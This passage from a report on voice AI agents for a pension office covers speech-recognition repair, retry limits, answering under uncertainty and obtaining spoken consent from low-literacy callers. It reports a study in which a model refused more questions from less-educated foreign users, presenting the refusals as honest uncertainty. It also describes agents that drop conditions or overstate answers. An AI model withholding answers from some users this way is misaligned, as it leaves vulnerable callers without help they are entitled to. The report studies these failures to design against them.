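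Her new account number isn't on file, but the office may be able to ask the bank whether it belongs to someone with her name. Some countries' account numbers also contain check digits, which are calculated from the other digits. If the software mishears one digit, the check digits no longer match the rest of the number, and the agent can ask again immediately. Ray and Barres found that, on calls involving several values, checking each value before moving on and retrying after an error raised the share of fully correct calls from 64% to 82%. They tested the two steps together, so it's unclear how much each contributed.

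Offering two options is also an old idea, and Paek and Horvitz list it as a possible repair. But the agent's two best guesses will often sound alike, and a caller on a bad line may not hear the difference between "Rampur" and "Rajpur". The agent can add landmarks and ask, "Rampur by the sugar mill, or Rajpur by the river?" It should also say that she can answer "neither", because otherwise she may choose one just to be polite.

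The agent can avoid asking a widow to spell the name of her village by saving the few seconds of audio in which she says it. The clerk who approves her request then listens to the recording and types the name. This takes the widow no extra time, but the clerk may have to call her back if the recording is unclear.

The office can compare these methods during its test with real callers by having each caller give the same detail in two ways.

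### Asking about the doubtful part

A question can also be too broad. If the agent misses one of ten digits and asks the widow to repeat the whole number, it may mishear a different digit. *Ask, Don't Guess* (Parashar, Jyothi and Sarawagi, 2026) describes PARDON, a system that asks the speaker to repeat only the doubtful words. PARDON quotes the words on either side of the gap and asks what came between them. A language model is then allowed to change only that part of the transcript.

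PARDON estimates whether hearing the words again in better conditions would improve the transcript, not just whether the transcript is wrong. The researchers trained it on conversations recorded by both a distant microphone and one close to the speaker. A clearer repetition would probably have helped where the two recordings gave different transcripts, but probably not where both gave the same wrong word.

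In office meetings recorded from a distance, PARDON removed 23% of word errors when a synthetic voice supplied the repeated words. It removed 16% when the replies came from the close microphone, which is probably nearer to what real speakers would achieve. Both results required roughly five interruptions a minute, which would be intolerable on a phone call. A language model that corrected the transcript without asking anything removed 6% of errors, and PARDON needed about two interruptions a minute to do better.

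Only a few values matter in a pension call, so the agent can limit its questions to those. For the widow's number, it might say, "I heard four, one, seven, and then I missed one. What comes after seven?" Nobody seems to have tested whether callers who read slowly can find their place in the number, or whether they do better starting again.

The agent should also consider why it is unsure. In *Proactive for Uncertainty*, Peng, Ma and colleagues (2026) built one detector for speech the software couldn't hear because of noise or a bad line, and another for speech it heard clearly but couldn't interpret, such as a rare name or an unfamiliar accent. If noise is the problem, the agent asks the caller to repeat the words or move somewhere quieter. If it can't interpret a word, it asks the caller to explain or spell it. A third detector looks for words missing from the transcript.

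On clear recordings of financial calls, the detectors caught 58% of the wrong words, while a confidence score with about as many false alarms caught 24%. On accented English, the detectors caught 39% and the confidence score caught 13%. Missing about six in ten errors in accented speech is a serious weakness for a service whose callers speak many dialects.

Peng and colleagues then let the agent ask questions for up to three rounds, with a language model simulating the user. The table shows the word error rate after each round.

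| Recordings | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial calls with added noise | 17.6% | 15.2% | 13.9% | 12.1% |
| Indian-accented English | 6.1% | 4.9% | 4.8% | 4.7% |

Every round helped with noise, but nearly all the improvement for accented speech came in the first round. Even that result overstates the benefit, because the simulated replies used a standard voice without the accent. When the replies kept the original speaker's accent, about a third of the improvement disappeared, and the final error rate was 5.2%. For the widow, the agent would also need to use one of the substitutes wherever this system asks for spelling.

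### Over-asking and a limit on retries

Each question seems quick, but a long series of them can exhaust the caller. If the routine that Ray and Barres tested adds 21 to 28 seconds per value, using it for all 12 fields of a form would add four to six minutes. A caller who has already confirmed eight correct values may say "yes" to the ninth without listening, which lowers q just when the agent reaches the account number. The agent should keep the full routine for details where an error would do serious harm.

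Paek and Horvitz note that asking someone to repeat something does little harm the first time, but that by the second or third time the harm seems to grow faster than the number of requests, as people become frustrated. Suppose the widow has confirmed her number, and a second check would raise the chance that it is right from 98% to 98.5%, saving her three minutes on average. If the check takes a minute and makes 5% of callers hang up, each of whom loses an hour getting through again, it wastes four minutes on average, so the agent should stop after one confirmation.

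If a user says the number is wrong, it is clearly worth asking again. The agent should keep its first result, because two matching results are usually better evidence than one. But if the software misinterprets the way the user says "seven", it may make the same mistake twice, and the match will make the wrong number look more certain. This is a good reason to change the method on the second attempt, for example from speech to keypad.

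A reasonable starting limit is two attempts per value, with a different method for the second. If both fail, the agent should hand the call to a person, though a third attempt may help if the only problem is noise. The office should also limit repeated questions across the whole call, since a caller who has trouble with three values in a row probably needs a person. These limits are proposals, and the office should adjust them after seeing where callers succeed and where they hang up.

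A service should count questions, hang-ups and handovers separately for each dialect, because it can have equal error rates across dialects and still be much harder for some callers to use. Parashar and colleagues warn that speakers with under-represented accents may face more interruptions, although they did not measure this.

When the agent hands over the widow's call, it should give the clerk the values she has confirmed, the one still in doubt and the recording of her saying it, so that the widow doesn't have to start again. Confirming the number does not authorise the change, so the clerk must still get her agreement to the whole change. If no clerk is free, the agent should leave her bank details unchanged, save the request and tell her when someone will call her back.

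## Answering when the rules or the facts are uncertain

An agent can recognize every word correctly and still be unable to answer the question. Suppose the widow asks, "When will I get the two payments I missed?" The software may give its transcript of her words a confidence score of 99%, but that score doesn't cover the office's rules or the state of her file. The answer can be uncertain for several reasons, and the agent has to identify which one applies.

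| What is uncertain | In the widow's case | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | She may also qualify for a widow's supplement | Her income and household details, which the agent can ask for |
| The current rule | The office changed a deadline last month | The latest dated official text |
| A record | Her file has no proof this year that she is alive | Her own answer, then a clerk's search |
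| A payment | The system shows "sent", but her bank has not confirmed it | The bank |

### How an answer loses its conditions

Suppose the pension office has this rule: "If the office approves new bank details by the 20th, payments restart the next month. Missed payments come at the same time, unless the life certificate has expired." (A life certificate is a yearly proof that the pensioner is alive.) The agent has to find the rule, apply it to the pensioner's file, translate it and shorten it for speech.

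| Step | Possible error | What the widow believes |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the text | The agent finds last year's version, with a deadline of the 25th | She has five more days |
| Applying the rule | It doesn't check the date of her certificate | The missed payments are on their way |
| Translating | "By the 20th" becomes "after the 20th" | She should wait before sending her details |
| Shortening | "Your missed payments will come next month" | There are no conditions |

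Each wrong version is a fluent sentence, so the widow has no reason to doubt it. Someone who could read might compare the answer with the office's letter. In California's food assistance programme, the written notice is often the only public explanation of a decision, according to *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025). The widow has her letter at home but can't read it, so the agent should be able to open the office's copy and explain it to her.

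Finding and applying rules is still hard for the best models. Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* (2026) tests them on questions about SNAP, the main US food assistance programme, and checks each reply for about seven points that policy experts require. In October 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 5, got 77% of the points. Models did worst on local office procedures, recent rule changes and questions that combine several rules.

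In an earlier round, 12 models averaged 28% when they had to answer at once, 33% with web search, 53% when they could ask a simulated client questions, and 58% with both. An agent that asks the widow about her certificate will therefore probably do better than one that only searches the web. These scores are approximate, because the model that graded the replies agreed with experts on only 81% of the points they both judged.

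The best-scoring models were also far too slow for a phone call. Claude Opus 5 took an average of 30 minutes per question. Gemini 3.8 Flash took just over three minutes and scored 65%. An office can prepare answers to common questions in advance by having a strong model draft them, experts correct them and native speakers check the translations.

In *HeyFriend Helper*, Juarez, Rai and colleagues (2026) did something similar for a four-week study with 25 participants in Chicago. They instructed their assistant to give stored answers word for word to 20 common questions and let a language model answer everything else freely. A pension office should be stricter about questions outside the approved set, since they are more likely to involve unusual cases. Stored answers also can't resolve questions about a caller's own file, as people who called the US Social Security agent found.

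Shortening answers also has risks. *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (Majithia, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on questions based on the UK government's website. When shown three sample answers, six models made fewer claims per reply, and five of those six also scored lower on a measure that rewards correct claims and coverage of the official answer. The drops were small, at most 0.045 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the models were answering from memory, but the results suggest that a model told to be brief won't reliably keep the facts that matter.

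The office can guard against this by storing each approved answer with a list of the conditions that any shortened version must keep, and checking the shortened version against that list before anyone hears it. The office can put simple conditions, such as the deadline, in code. Georgetown University's Beeck Center found that language models convert policy into code more accurately when the logic is simple, and recommends that people review the results.

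### Matching people to services

*HoosierHelp* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents keep track of conditions during a conversation. Seven language models held 240 text chats with simulated people who needed food, housing or other help in Indiana. The agent had to ask about each person's situation, search 3,971 real services by place, time, documents and eligibility, and recommend the one right service for each need. The table shows the two models that did best on the two main measures.

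| Share of chats | Qwen3.7-Max | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent recommended the right services | 67.5% | 64.2% |
| Agent's search included every requirement correctly | 36.7% | 38.8% |
| Right services, when the person's first choice was available | 82.5% | 72.5% |
| Right services, when it was not | 52.5% | 55.8% |
| Right services, when the person contradicted themselves | 41.7% | 18.8% |

The agents often found the right service even after losing or changing a requirement, but this was partly luck. If an agent loses the detail that a woman has no identity card, it may send her to an office that turns her away.

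All seven models did much worse in chats where the first search found nothing and the agent was supposed to ask whether another time or place would suit the user. Similarly, if the agent searched for the widow's file under her new account number, it would find nothing and might tell her that she has no pension when it should have asked for another detail.

In the contradictory chats, a person might say that Thursday morning was both fine and impossible. The person gave the true answer if the agent asked, but no model got the search fully right in more than 15% of these chats. Real callers also contradict themselves, especially when they repeat what a neighbour told them about a letter.

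The simulated people typed in English, and Li and colleagues had removed services whose records were hard to interpret. A phone agent with a messier database could easily do worse, though newer models may do better.

### Worse answers for people with less schooling

An agent may also give different callers different answers to the same question. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, gave three models 1,817 multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions. They put a short biography of the user before each question, varying the person's education, English proficiency and country.

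In one comparison, the biographies differed almost only in schooling and country. Claude Opus answered 94.8% of the science questions correctly for a well-educated Iranian and 69.3% for an Iranian with little schooling. GPT-4 scored between 95% and 97% for everyone. On the misconceptions test, Llama 3 did better for the less educated Iranian than with no biography, so the effect depends heavily on the model.

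Refusals are the most worrying result for a benefits service. Claude refused 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% when it had no biography. It gave other users the right answer to one question it refused, yet the refusal sounded like honest uncertainty: "I would not want to guess and possibly mislead you." An office that trains its agent to admit doubt should check that it doesn't express more doubt to callers who sound uneducated.

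All three models are now old, and the biographies were caricatures that no real caller would recite, but a phone agent's transcript would still include the caller's grammar. The office can easily check whether phrasing changes the answers by asking its agent the same questions in formal language and in the way villagers ask them. If it does, the office can have the agent first turn each request into a standard question, then look up the answer from that question alone.

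### Who would notice a wrong answer

Jo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AI Trust Reshaping Administrative Burdens*, interviewed ten Americans whose applications for SNAP had been rejected at least once. Each tried a GPT-4o assistant that had the official policy manual and warned them it could be wrong. Five accepted its answers without wanting to check them. Others said they would look for the official website or ring the office, which brings back some of the work the assistant was meant to save.

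The participants expected to avoid hours on hold, and one liked being able to ask questions all day without bothering anyone. A low-literacy caller might value that even more. But nine of the ten participants had a university degree, and all came from an online forum. If half of such a group would accept an answer unchecked, a warning is poor protection for someone who cannot check. The sample is too small to estimate how common it is to accept answers unchecked.

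Even trained people with the text in front of them miss errors. In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) gave 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles charities 45 difficult questions about SNAP. Without help they got 49% right, and with a chatbot that was at least 96% accurate they got 76%. But on easy questions, a wrong suggestion cut their accuracy from 75% to about 30%. Their opinions of the chatbot's accuracy were almost unrelated to its true accuracy.

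When the agent hands over a call, it should give the clerk the details the caller has confirmed, her question and the official text it found. It should leave out its own guess, because the clerk may adopt it. The caseworkers' 49% is also a reminder that a hard question needs a clerk who specialises in that programme.

### Saying "probably" aloud

People understand words that express doubt, such as "possibly", very differently. The review *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) reports that "possible" can mean anything from a 17% to an 89% chance. People also tend to think the same word means a higher chance when the outcome is more serious. If the agent tells a widow she "might" lose her pension, she may think she probably will.

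Giving the uncertainty in numbers doesn't solve the problem. In *Voicing Uncertainty* (Stokes, Sanker and colleagues, 2024), 218 Americans used temperature forecasts to decide whether to salt icy roads. Some saw a graph, some read a paragraph of likely temperatures and ranges, and others heard the same paragraph in a synthetic voice. The listeners made sensible decisions less often than the readers and took more bad risks, but they were slightly more confident (85.5 compared with 82.4 on a scale from 50 to 100). They could replay the forecast, and 12 people wrote the numbers down, which the widow couldn't do.

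People in doubt tend to answer late, pause often, speak slowly and end on a rising pitch, according to *Audio-Text Cross-Attention with Psycholinguistic Support Features for Ambivalence/Hesitancy Recognition* (2026). Synthetic speech may say "might" in the same firm tone as a fact. A delay caused by a slow database could also make a certain answer sound doubtful, so the agent should explain the delay by saying, "I'm looking at your file."

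Callers often pass answers on to relatives. *Training LLMs to Recognize Hedges in Spontaneous Narratives* (2024) describes an experiment in which listeners remembered hedged details better than plain ones but were less likely to repeat them. If the widow hears "you may perhaps need your pension card", she may not mention the card to the son who is taking her to the office, and they could arrive without it. "Bring your pension card" is safer, even if she might not need it.

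This research includes almost no listeners with low literacy. Only two of the 218 people in the road-salt experiment had not finished high school, and studies of how people who cannot read understand spoken statements of uncertainty seem to be rare, if any exist. An office should therefore play different wordings to some of its own callers and ask what they would do next.

### A wrong yes and a wrong no

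If the agent wrongly tells the widow she qualifies for a supplement, she may waste a journey. If the office then makes the same mistake and pays her, she may have to repay money she has already spent, and the office may be liable for the bad advice. If the agent wrongly tells her she does not qualify, she may never claim the supplement.

Suppose the supplement is worth 12,000 rupees over a year, and applying costs her 400 in fares and lost wages. Suppose also that the office wrongly approves 5% of ineligible applicants and later reclaims 6,000 from each. Counting the whole repayment as a loss, an ineligible applicant loses 400 + 0.05 × 6,000 = 700 rupees on average. If p is the chance that she qualifies, applying is worthwhile when

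p × 11,600 > (1 − p) × 700

which is true whenever p is above about 6%. So the agent should be very sure before it tells her not to apply.

The voice agent should not send every caller with a 10% chance of qualifying to the office, because nine in ten would go for nothing and the queue would grow. It would usually be better for the agent to ask a few more questions, or for a clerk to check by phone before the caller travels.

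Wrong refusals also lead to fewer complaints than wasted journeys do, so an office that adjusts its agent in response to complaints will make it refuse too often. Jo and colleagues cite research in which about half of the people eligible for SNAP believed they were not, so a wrong refusal may confirm what a caller already thinks.

The balance changes when the caller asks whether she has to do something. If her son moves in and she asks whether to report it, the agent should tell her to, because a wrong "no" could lead to her losing the benefit or being accused of fraud, while an unnecessary report takes a few minutes.

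### Choosing what to say

The agent should look for advice that works either way before it mentions any doubt. In a sample conversation published by Vals AI, a simulated client asked how long unused SNAP money stays on a card in Missouri. The model couldn't confirm whether the nine-month limit ran from each deposit or from the last purchase, so it advised spending the money within nine months of each deposit, which is safe under both rules. Its full reply was several pages long, but a caller needs only the sentence containing that advice.

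If no such advice exists, the agent has four choices.

| Choice | When to use it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | The rule is current and the file is complete | "The office sent your pension on Monday." |
| Answer with one condition | One fact is missing, and the caller knows it or can find out | "You can claim this if you live alone." |
| Say what is missing and how to get it | The agent can't answer yet, but there is a clear next step | "I can't see whether the bank has the money. Ask them on Thursday." |
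| Decline and hand over | Official texts conflict, the case is unusual, or a mistake would be very harmful | "I don't know. I'll put you through to someone who can check." |

Limiting an answer to one condition is sensible because the caller has to remember it. If an answer depends on three facts, the agent should ask about two of them before answering and state the third as the condition.

Models rarely decline to answer unless told to. None of the 11 models that Majithia and colleagues tested declined more than 1.6% of questions. Every question had an official answer, so a perfect model would have had no reason to decline, but these models made many mistakes. The office therefore needs to write down when its agent must decline, for example whenever the newest text the agent can find is older than the last rule change.

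The widow in the earlier example asked about her two missed payments. A clerk approved her new account before the 20th, but her file contains no life certificate for this year. She may not have submitted one, or the office may have lost it. The agent could answer in any of these ways.

| Version | What the agent says |
|---|---|
| Overconfident | "Good news! Both missed payments will reach your new account next month." |
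| Hedged to uselessness | "Your payments may possibly be released in due course, subject to verification, although timings vary and I cannot guarantee an outcome. Please consult the official guidance." |
| Short, with a next step | "I can't say yet when the missed payments will come. I can't find your life certificate for this year. Did you give one?" |

The first answer is the most pleasant to hear but could do the most harm. She might borrow against money that isn't coming, and she has no reason to look for the certificate until next month.

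The second answer contains no false statement, so it would pass a test that only counts errors. But it doesn't mention the certificate, and it sends a woman who cannot read to a written document. She would probably ring again or give up.

In the third answer, the agent says once that it is unsure, names what is missing and asks the question that decides what she should do next. If she says no, the agent can tell her, "Take your pension card to the post office. They can make one for you." If she says yes, it should pass her to a clerk who can search for the certificate, because sending her to get another could waste a day. The agent should use whatever name her neighbours use for the certificate, since she may have given one every year without knowing what the office calls it.

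## Obtaining consent by voice

Before the office can act on the widow's request, it needs her agreement to several things. A website would give each one its own checkbox. A voice agent might combine them in one question: "I'll record this call, check your details with your bank and update your account. Is that OK?" If she says yes, she may be agreeing only to the account update, which is what she rang about.

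| Request | What her "yes" allows | What should happen if she says no |
|---|---|---|
| Talk to a machine | The agent continues the call | A clerk takes over |
| Record the call | The office keeps her voice | A clerk writes down her request |
| Share her data | The office asks her new bank whether the account is hers | She shows her bank card or passbook instead |
| Sign the request | Her spoken words count as a signature | She signs on paper |
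| Authorise the change | The office pays her pension into the new account | Her record stays as it is |

The agent should ask for these one at a time, and for the last only after reading back the exact details of the change.

### When a "yes" is not consent

Consent is valid if the caller has and understands the relevant information, is free to refuse, has the capacity to decide, and is the person entitled to decide. A caller can give a quick "yes" even when any of these conditions is not met.

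| Condition | How the widow's "yes" could fail it |
|---|---|
| Information | The agent never mentioned that it would contact her bank |
| Understanding | She thinks "update your account" means that the missing money will arrive today |
| Freedom to refuse | She believes that saying no to a government office will cost her the pension |
| Capacity | She is feverish and agrees to whatever she hears |
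| Right person | Her nephew is answering for her |

A recording of the call would expose the first failure but might not reveal any of the others.

Capacity to consent means being able to understand a decision and weigh it up. Being unable to read doesn't affect it, and the agent shouldn't judge it from a slow or hesitant voice, which may only be due to a bad phone line. A better warning sign is a "yes" to a question that has no yes-or-no answer, such as "Which bank is it?" The agent should then ask again in simpler words, and pass the call to a clerk if the answer still makes no sense.

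### The Airtel Payments Bank case

Consent can fail badly when one transaction covers two purposes, as it did with the Indian phone company Airtel in 2017. Indian households in the cooking-gas subsidy scheme pay the full price for a cylinder and receive the subsidy in a bank account linked to Aadhaar, the national ID. When Airtel used Aadhaar to check its mobile customers' identities, it also opened accounts for them at Airtel Payments Bank and linked the accounts to the system that routes government benefits, according to the Ministry of Electronics & Information Technology's *Siphoning off subsidy funds of subscribers* (2018). The subsidies then went to the new accounts.

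Many customers did not know that they had these accounts. Airtel's retailers had opened some without telling them, according to sources cited in BloombergQuint's *UIDAI Suspends Airtel, Airtel Payments Bank’s eKYC Licence* (2017). UIDAI, the authority that runs Aadhaar, also found that Airtel's app briefly showed a consent box when it opened. Airtel had already ticked the box, which gave consent to create or upgrade a wallet "using existing Airtel mobile KYC". KYC ("know your customer") means the identity checks that banks must make. Even a fluent reader could have missed the box or failed to understand it.

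UIDAI sent a first notice on 18 September. Airtel replied that it had separated account opening from the checks on phone customers, but complaints continued. After a second notice on 24 November, the company said it had opened no account without consent and had added safeguards. UIDAI rejected that answer and, on 15 December, suspended the company's licence to run Aadhaar identity checks. Six days later it restored the licence temporarily so that Airtel could comply with a Supreme Court order on checking phone customers. UIDAI barred Airtel from using those checks to obtain consent for bank accounts or any other product.

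Early reports put the diverted money at 470 million rupees and the number of customers at over 2.3 million. Two days later Airtel offered to return 1.9 billion rupees to 3.1 million customers, according to BloombergQuint's *Airtel To Return Rs 190 Crore Subsidy To Original Accounts* (2017). That is an average of about 600 rupees per customer.

Like the widow, the people affected found out when money failed to arrive. The Ministry of Petroleum & Natural Gas' *Gas subsidy through post offices* (2018) says the ministry traced most complaints about missing subsidies to accounts that Airtel had linked, and confirms that Airtel returned the money with interest. UIDAI had ordered the company to text its customers about the reversal, which would not have informed those who could not read.

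UIDAI fined Airtel and its bank 12.7 million rupees each. The Reserve Bank of India (2018) fined the bank another 50 million rupees after complaints that it had opened accounts without clear or specific consent. The three fines total about 4% of the money Airtel offered to return.

A voice agent could easily repeat this failure. If the widow calls to report a new phone number and says "yes" to a long sentence that also mentions a savings account, the office will have a recording of her agreeing to both. The agent should therefore ask a separate question for each purpose and treat silence as a no. The office should also use code to prevent the software from reusing her answer for anything else. Because a bank gains from new deposits, an office that hires a bank or phone company to run its agent should keep that company's products out of the call.

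### Telephonic signatures in US food assistance

A telephonic signature is spoken assent that the law accepts in place of a written signature. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Office operations and application processing* (2018) sets out detailed rules for these signatures in SNAP.

1. The state declares in its official plan that it accepts signatures by phone. States that don't choose this option must still accept unwritten signatures where civil rights law requires it.
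2. During the call, the state records the applicant's spoken assent and a summary of what she is assenting to, such as her details read back to her.
3. It links the recording to her application, so that staff can find it with the rest of her file.
4. It protects her against impersonation, identity theft and invasions of privacy.
5. It follows the programme's rules on serving people in other languages.
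6. It leaves her free to apply and sign in writing.
7. It promptly gives her a written copy of the completed application, with a simple way to correct mistakes.

States have a lot of freedom in how they obtain consent by voice. Idaho names each audio file after the case number and the time of the recording, according to *SNAP Telephonic Signature Guidance* (2014) from the Food and Nutrition Service, the federal agency that runs SNAP. In San Diego County, a community organisation fills in the application with the client over the phone, explains her rights and responsibilities, and then records her confirming her name and details such as her date of birth. This is a fairly weak safeguard against impersonation, since a relative would know both.

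The recorded summary is the most useful of these steps for someone who cannot read, because she hears the details before she agrees. The 2014 guidance required states to record only the assent, and the later regulations added the summary.

A caller may sign a SNAP application before giving most of her details. SNAP pays benefits back to the month of application, and a phone application counts from the day the applicant gives her spoken assent. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *SNAP & Medicaid Telephonic Signature Toolkit* explains that the agency therefore recommends asking for the name, address and signature first. States must not then demand another signature. This protects a caller whose line drops halfway through, but her early "yes" is not evidence that she agreed with the answers she gave later. An agent can still read the finished application back and invite corrections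 without making her sign again.

### Signing without a recording

During the pandemic, the Food and Nutrition Service let states replace the recording with a note in the case file. Its *Standardized Terms & Conditions of Approval* required the note to include the client's name, the date and time, a summary of what she agreed to, and her responses. Those terms have expired, but states can now get a waiver to use case notes on an ongoing basis.

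Oregon has extended its waiver for recorded telephonic signatures in SNAP to 30 June 2028. According to the Oregon Eligibility Partnership's *SNAP Recorded Telephonic Signature Waiver* (2026), a worker selects "unrecorded verbal signature" from a list, and the computer adds a standard note that the person attested to her name and address, the purpose of the signature and the date. The standard wording doesn't include a summary of what she heard or any of her own words, so the note won't help to settle a later dispute about an answer on the form.

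Other states still record calls. Wisconsin keeps only the part that contains the signature, while a partnership in Pennsylvania has recorded whole calls. Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, requires an audio recording because its own exception ended after June 2025. A state that wants one signature to serve both programmes therefore has to record it.

A recording is more important when a voice agent, rather than a worker, takes the call. SNAP's rules for paper forms let people who cannot write their name sign with an X, and a state may ask for a witness, who can be a member of staff. Under Oregon's waiver, the worker who writes the note is in effect the witness. If a voice agent wrote the note, there would be no human witness, and the agent might have misheard the caller.

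### A copy she can listen to

The written copy is meant to let people find errors made during the call, but the widow can't check hers unless she finds someone to read it to her. Under a waiver like Oregon's, she might have neither a recording nor a copy she could use.

For an audio copy, the office could use speech synthesis to read out a summary of its saved record in the caller's language. A recording of the call alone would not be enough, because she might have to search through fifteen minutes of conversation to find one wrong digit. The summary should come from the saved record because one made from the transcript would miss any mistake introduced after transcription. She should be able to hear the summary by ringing a free number, stop after each item, and say "that's wrong".

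She would also need a way to reach the summary without remembering a code. The agent could recognise her phone number and then ask for her date of birth and the digits on her pension card. On a shared phone, it should do this before mentioning a pension, and it should never leave the summary as a voicemail. The office should keep the summary available for at least as long as she can ask for a correction. It should still send the paper copy, because an adviser can read it.

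This would take some work. One state found that its computer system could not produce even the written copy that the law required, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities.

### Testing whether she understood

"Do you understand?" is a poor test because the caller may say another "yes" just to be polite. With teach-back, the agent asks the caller to say in her own words what it explained or what will happen. For example, it might ask "Where will your next pension go?", which a polite "yes" doesn't answer.

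The most relevant trials come from medicine, where researchers have to obtain consent from people who read poorly. Sudore, Landefeld and colleagues (2006), in *Use of a Modified Informed Consent Process among Vulnerable Patients*, read a simple consent form aloud to 204 people aged 50 or over, 40% of whom had limited literacy. In a process similar to teach-back, they asked seven questions about the form, explained again where needed, and repeated this until the person answered every question correctly.

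| Stage | Share who had answered every question correctly |
|---|---|
| After one pass | 28% |
| After two passes | 80% |
| After as many as needed | 98% |

People with lower literacy needed more passes.

Afolabi, McGrath and colleagues (2015), in *A Multimedia Consent Tool for Research Participants in the Gambia*, randomly assigned 311 adults who were eligible for a malaria trial to the standard explanation or to a multimedia tool. The median score on an audio questionnaire testing their understanding was 64% with the tool and 40% with the standard explanation, and a difference remained four weeks later. Women were more likely than men to understand poorly.

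One hearing is not enough, and this lesson carries over best to voice agents. Nearly three-quarters of the people in the American study missed something in a form someone had just read to them. The success rates carry over less well. That study had no comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from hearing the form again, and people can learn the right answers to a fixed set of questions without understanding much more. Both studies also took place face to face, and a basic phone cannot show pictures or video. But a change of bank account involves far fewer facts than a medical trial, so the widow may need only one extra explanation.

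Neither study tested a machine that has to judge the answers. The agent should accept "to the new bank" from the widow, but if she says "to the post office", it should explain again in different words, since repeating the same sentence more slowly may not help. The office should write down in advance which answers count as right, and have a clerk listen to a sample of the answers. After a second wrong answer, the agent should hand over to a person.

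Asking callers to explain every request back in their own words (teach-back) would make calls very long, but it is worth the time for facts that could change their minds, such as where the money will go.

### Shared phones and helpers

Someone other than the widow may be calling from the number in her file, so the agent has to ask who is speaking even when it recognises the number. It should also ask before using that phone for messages about her pension.

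Some people need a helper on the call, and an agent that treats every second voice as fraud would turn them away. For example, a woman's son might repeat the questions in the dialect she speaks at home, and she can still make the decision herself. The agent should ask her the consent question and wait for her own answer: "Your son can help you, but I need to hear this answer from you."

Sometimes a helper needs to decide or sign on someone's behalf. SNAP lets an authorised representative do this, and a pension office could use a similar arrangement if it verifies the representative's authority separately. A son's statement that he speaks for his mother is not enough, and neither is her saying "yes, he does" during a call that he controls.

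A helper who is paid for each completed form has an interest in the request going through, and a dishonest one may give his own account number instead of the client's. In San Diego County, the organisation that fills in the form records the client's own voice, which is better than recording the helper's assurance that the client agreed. Federal guidance gives the state ownership of such recordings, and a contractor must hand them over when the contract ends.

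The widow can't easily object while the helper is listening. If the agent asks "Is anyone pressuring you?", answering honestly may be dangerous. An office could instead tell every caller that pressing a certain number at any time will end the call without sending anything, and that a clerk will call back later. She could press it without speaking. This proposal is untested. On a shared phone, the helper might answer the return call, so she would need to be able to choose when it comes.

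### Refusing without losing service

The right to refuse to talk to a machine is of little use if callers who refuse have to wait on hold for an hour, as they could on the US Social Security line. Anyone facing that wait would probably agree to the machine.

Oregon's instructions say staff must not discourage people from applying in person or push them towards the phone to make the office's work easier. Staff may describe other options but must help with the method the person chose. A pension office could apply the same rule to its agent by forbidding it to ask a second time after a caller has asked to speak to a person.

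The office should check whether people who refuse the agent, or refuse to be recorded, wait longer for a result than everyone else. It should also be suspicious if almost nobody refuses. This may mean that callers don't realise they have a choice, rather than that the agent is excellent.

### Duties to disclose and give notice

Since 2 August 2026, people in the European Union have had a legal right to know when they are talking to an AI system, unless it is obvious. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, the duty to tell them falls on the system's provider, which can be a public authority that has an agent built and runs it under its own name. Older systems had a grace period until 2 December, but only for marking AI-generated content.

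In its guidelines, the European Commission (2026) interprets the duty for phone calls. The agent should state plainly at the start that it is AI. A tone is not enough, and the word "assistant" is too vague. One notice is usually sufficient, but the Commission expects reminders to be necessary in riskier situations, and it specifically mentions people with lower literacy. An agent that acts for someone should repeat that it is AI at key steps, such as when it asks for authorisation. It must also explain what it is whenever the caller seems to mistake it for a person, as some people did in the Bangalore money-transfer experiment.

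The disclosure duty ensures that the widow knows she is talking to a machine, but it does not give her the option of a clerk, so the office has to provide that choice itself. Agents that help decide who receives benefits may also count as high-risk systems under the Act. The start date for the duties on the main list of high-risk uses has moved to 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator.

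India's main rules on consent are not yet in force. The Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 requires consent to be "free, specific, informed, unconditional and unambiguous" (Indian Kanoon, *Section 6 in The Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023*). The accompanying rules require a notice in plain language that people can understand without any other document. They take effect on 13 May 2027 (DPDP Wiki, *Notice given by Data Fiduciary to Data Principal*). The part that began in November 2026 lets companies register as consent managers, which manage permissions on people's behalf (IANS, *Personal data protection*, 2026).

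The section of the Act reproduced by ICAI, India's accountancy institute, will require organisations to offer the notice in English or any of the 22 languages in the Eighth Schedule of the country's constitution. The list includes Maithili but not Bhojpuri or Chhattisgarhi. An office could therefore comply with the law by offering a Bhojpuri speaker a written Hindi notice that she couldn't read, or fully understand if someone read it to her. Withdrawing consent must also be about as easy as giving it, so if she can agree by phone, she should be able to withdraw by phone.

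A pension office may not need consent for most of its data processing. EY's *The Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023 and Rules 2025* (2025) shows that issuing a subsidy or benefit is a legal ground under the Act, separate from consent. Where that ground applies, the agent should tell the widow what the office will do with her data and not ask for her consent, because refusing would make no difference.

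### A script for the widow's call

The script below is for cases where she has a real choice about each request. The identity check and the account number come between the second and third steps.

| Step | What the agent says | What it does next |
|---|---|---|
| Machine | "This is the pension office. I'm a computer, not a person. Say 'person' at any time and I'll get you one." | Hands over if she asks |
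| Recording | "May I record this call, so a clerk can check what you tell me? If not, a clerk will write it down." | Records only after a clear yes |
| Data | "May I ask your new bank if this account is yours? I'll give them your name and the number." | If she refuses, tells her where she can show her card |
| Understanding | "If the clerk approves this, your pension will go to the new account. I want to check that I explained it well. Where will your pension go?" | Explains again after a wrong answer, and hands over after a second |
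| Signature | "I'm the office's computer. Shall I send this request to the clerk? If you say no, nothing changes, and your pension stays stopped until we have an account for it." | Sends it only after a clear yes |

Under the script, the agent tells the caller what the office will do and what happens if she refuses. The script leaves out how long the office keeps the recording, because most callers would forget this, but the agent should be able to tell anyone who asks.

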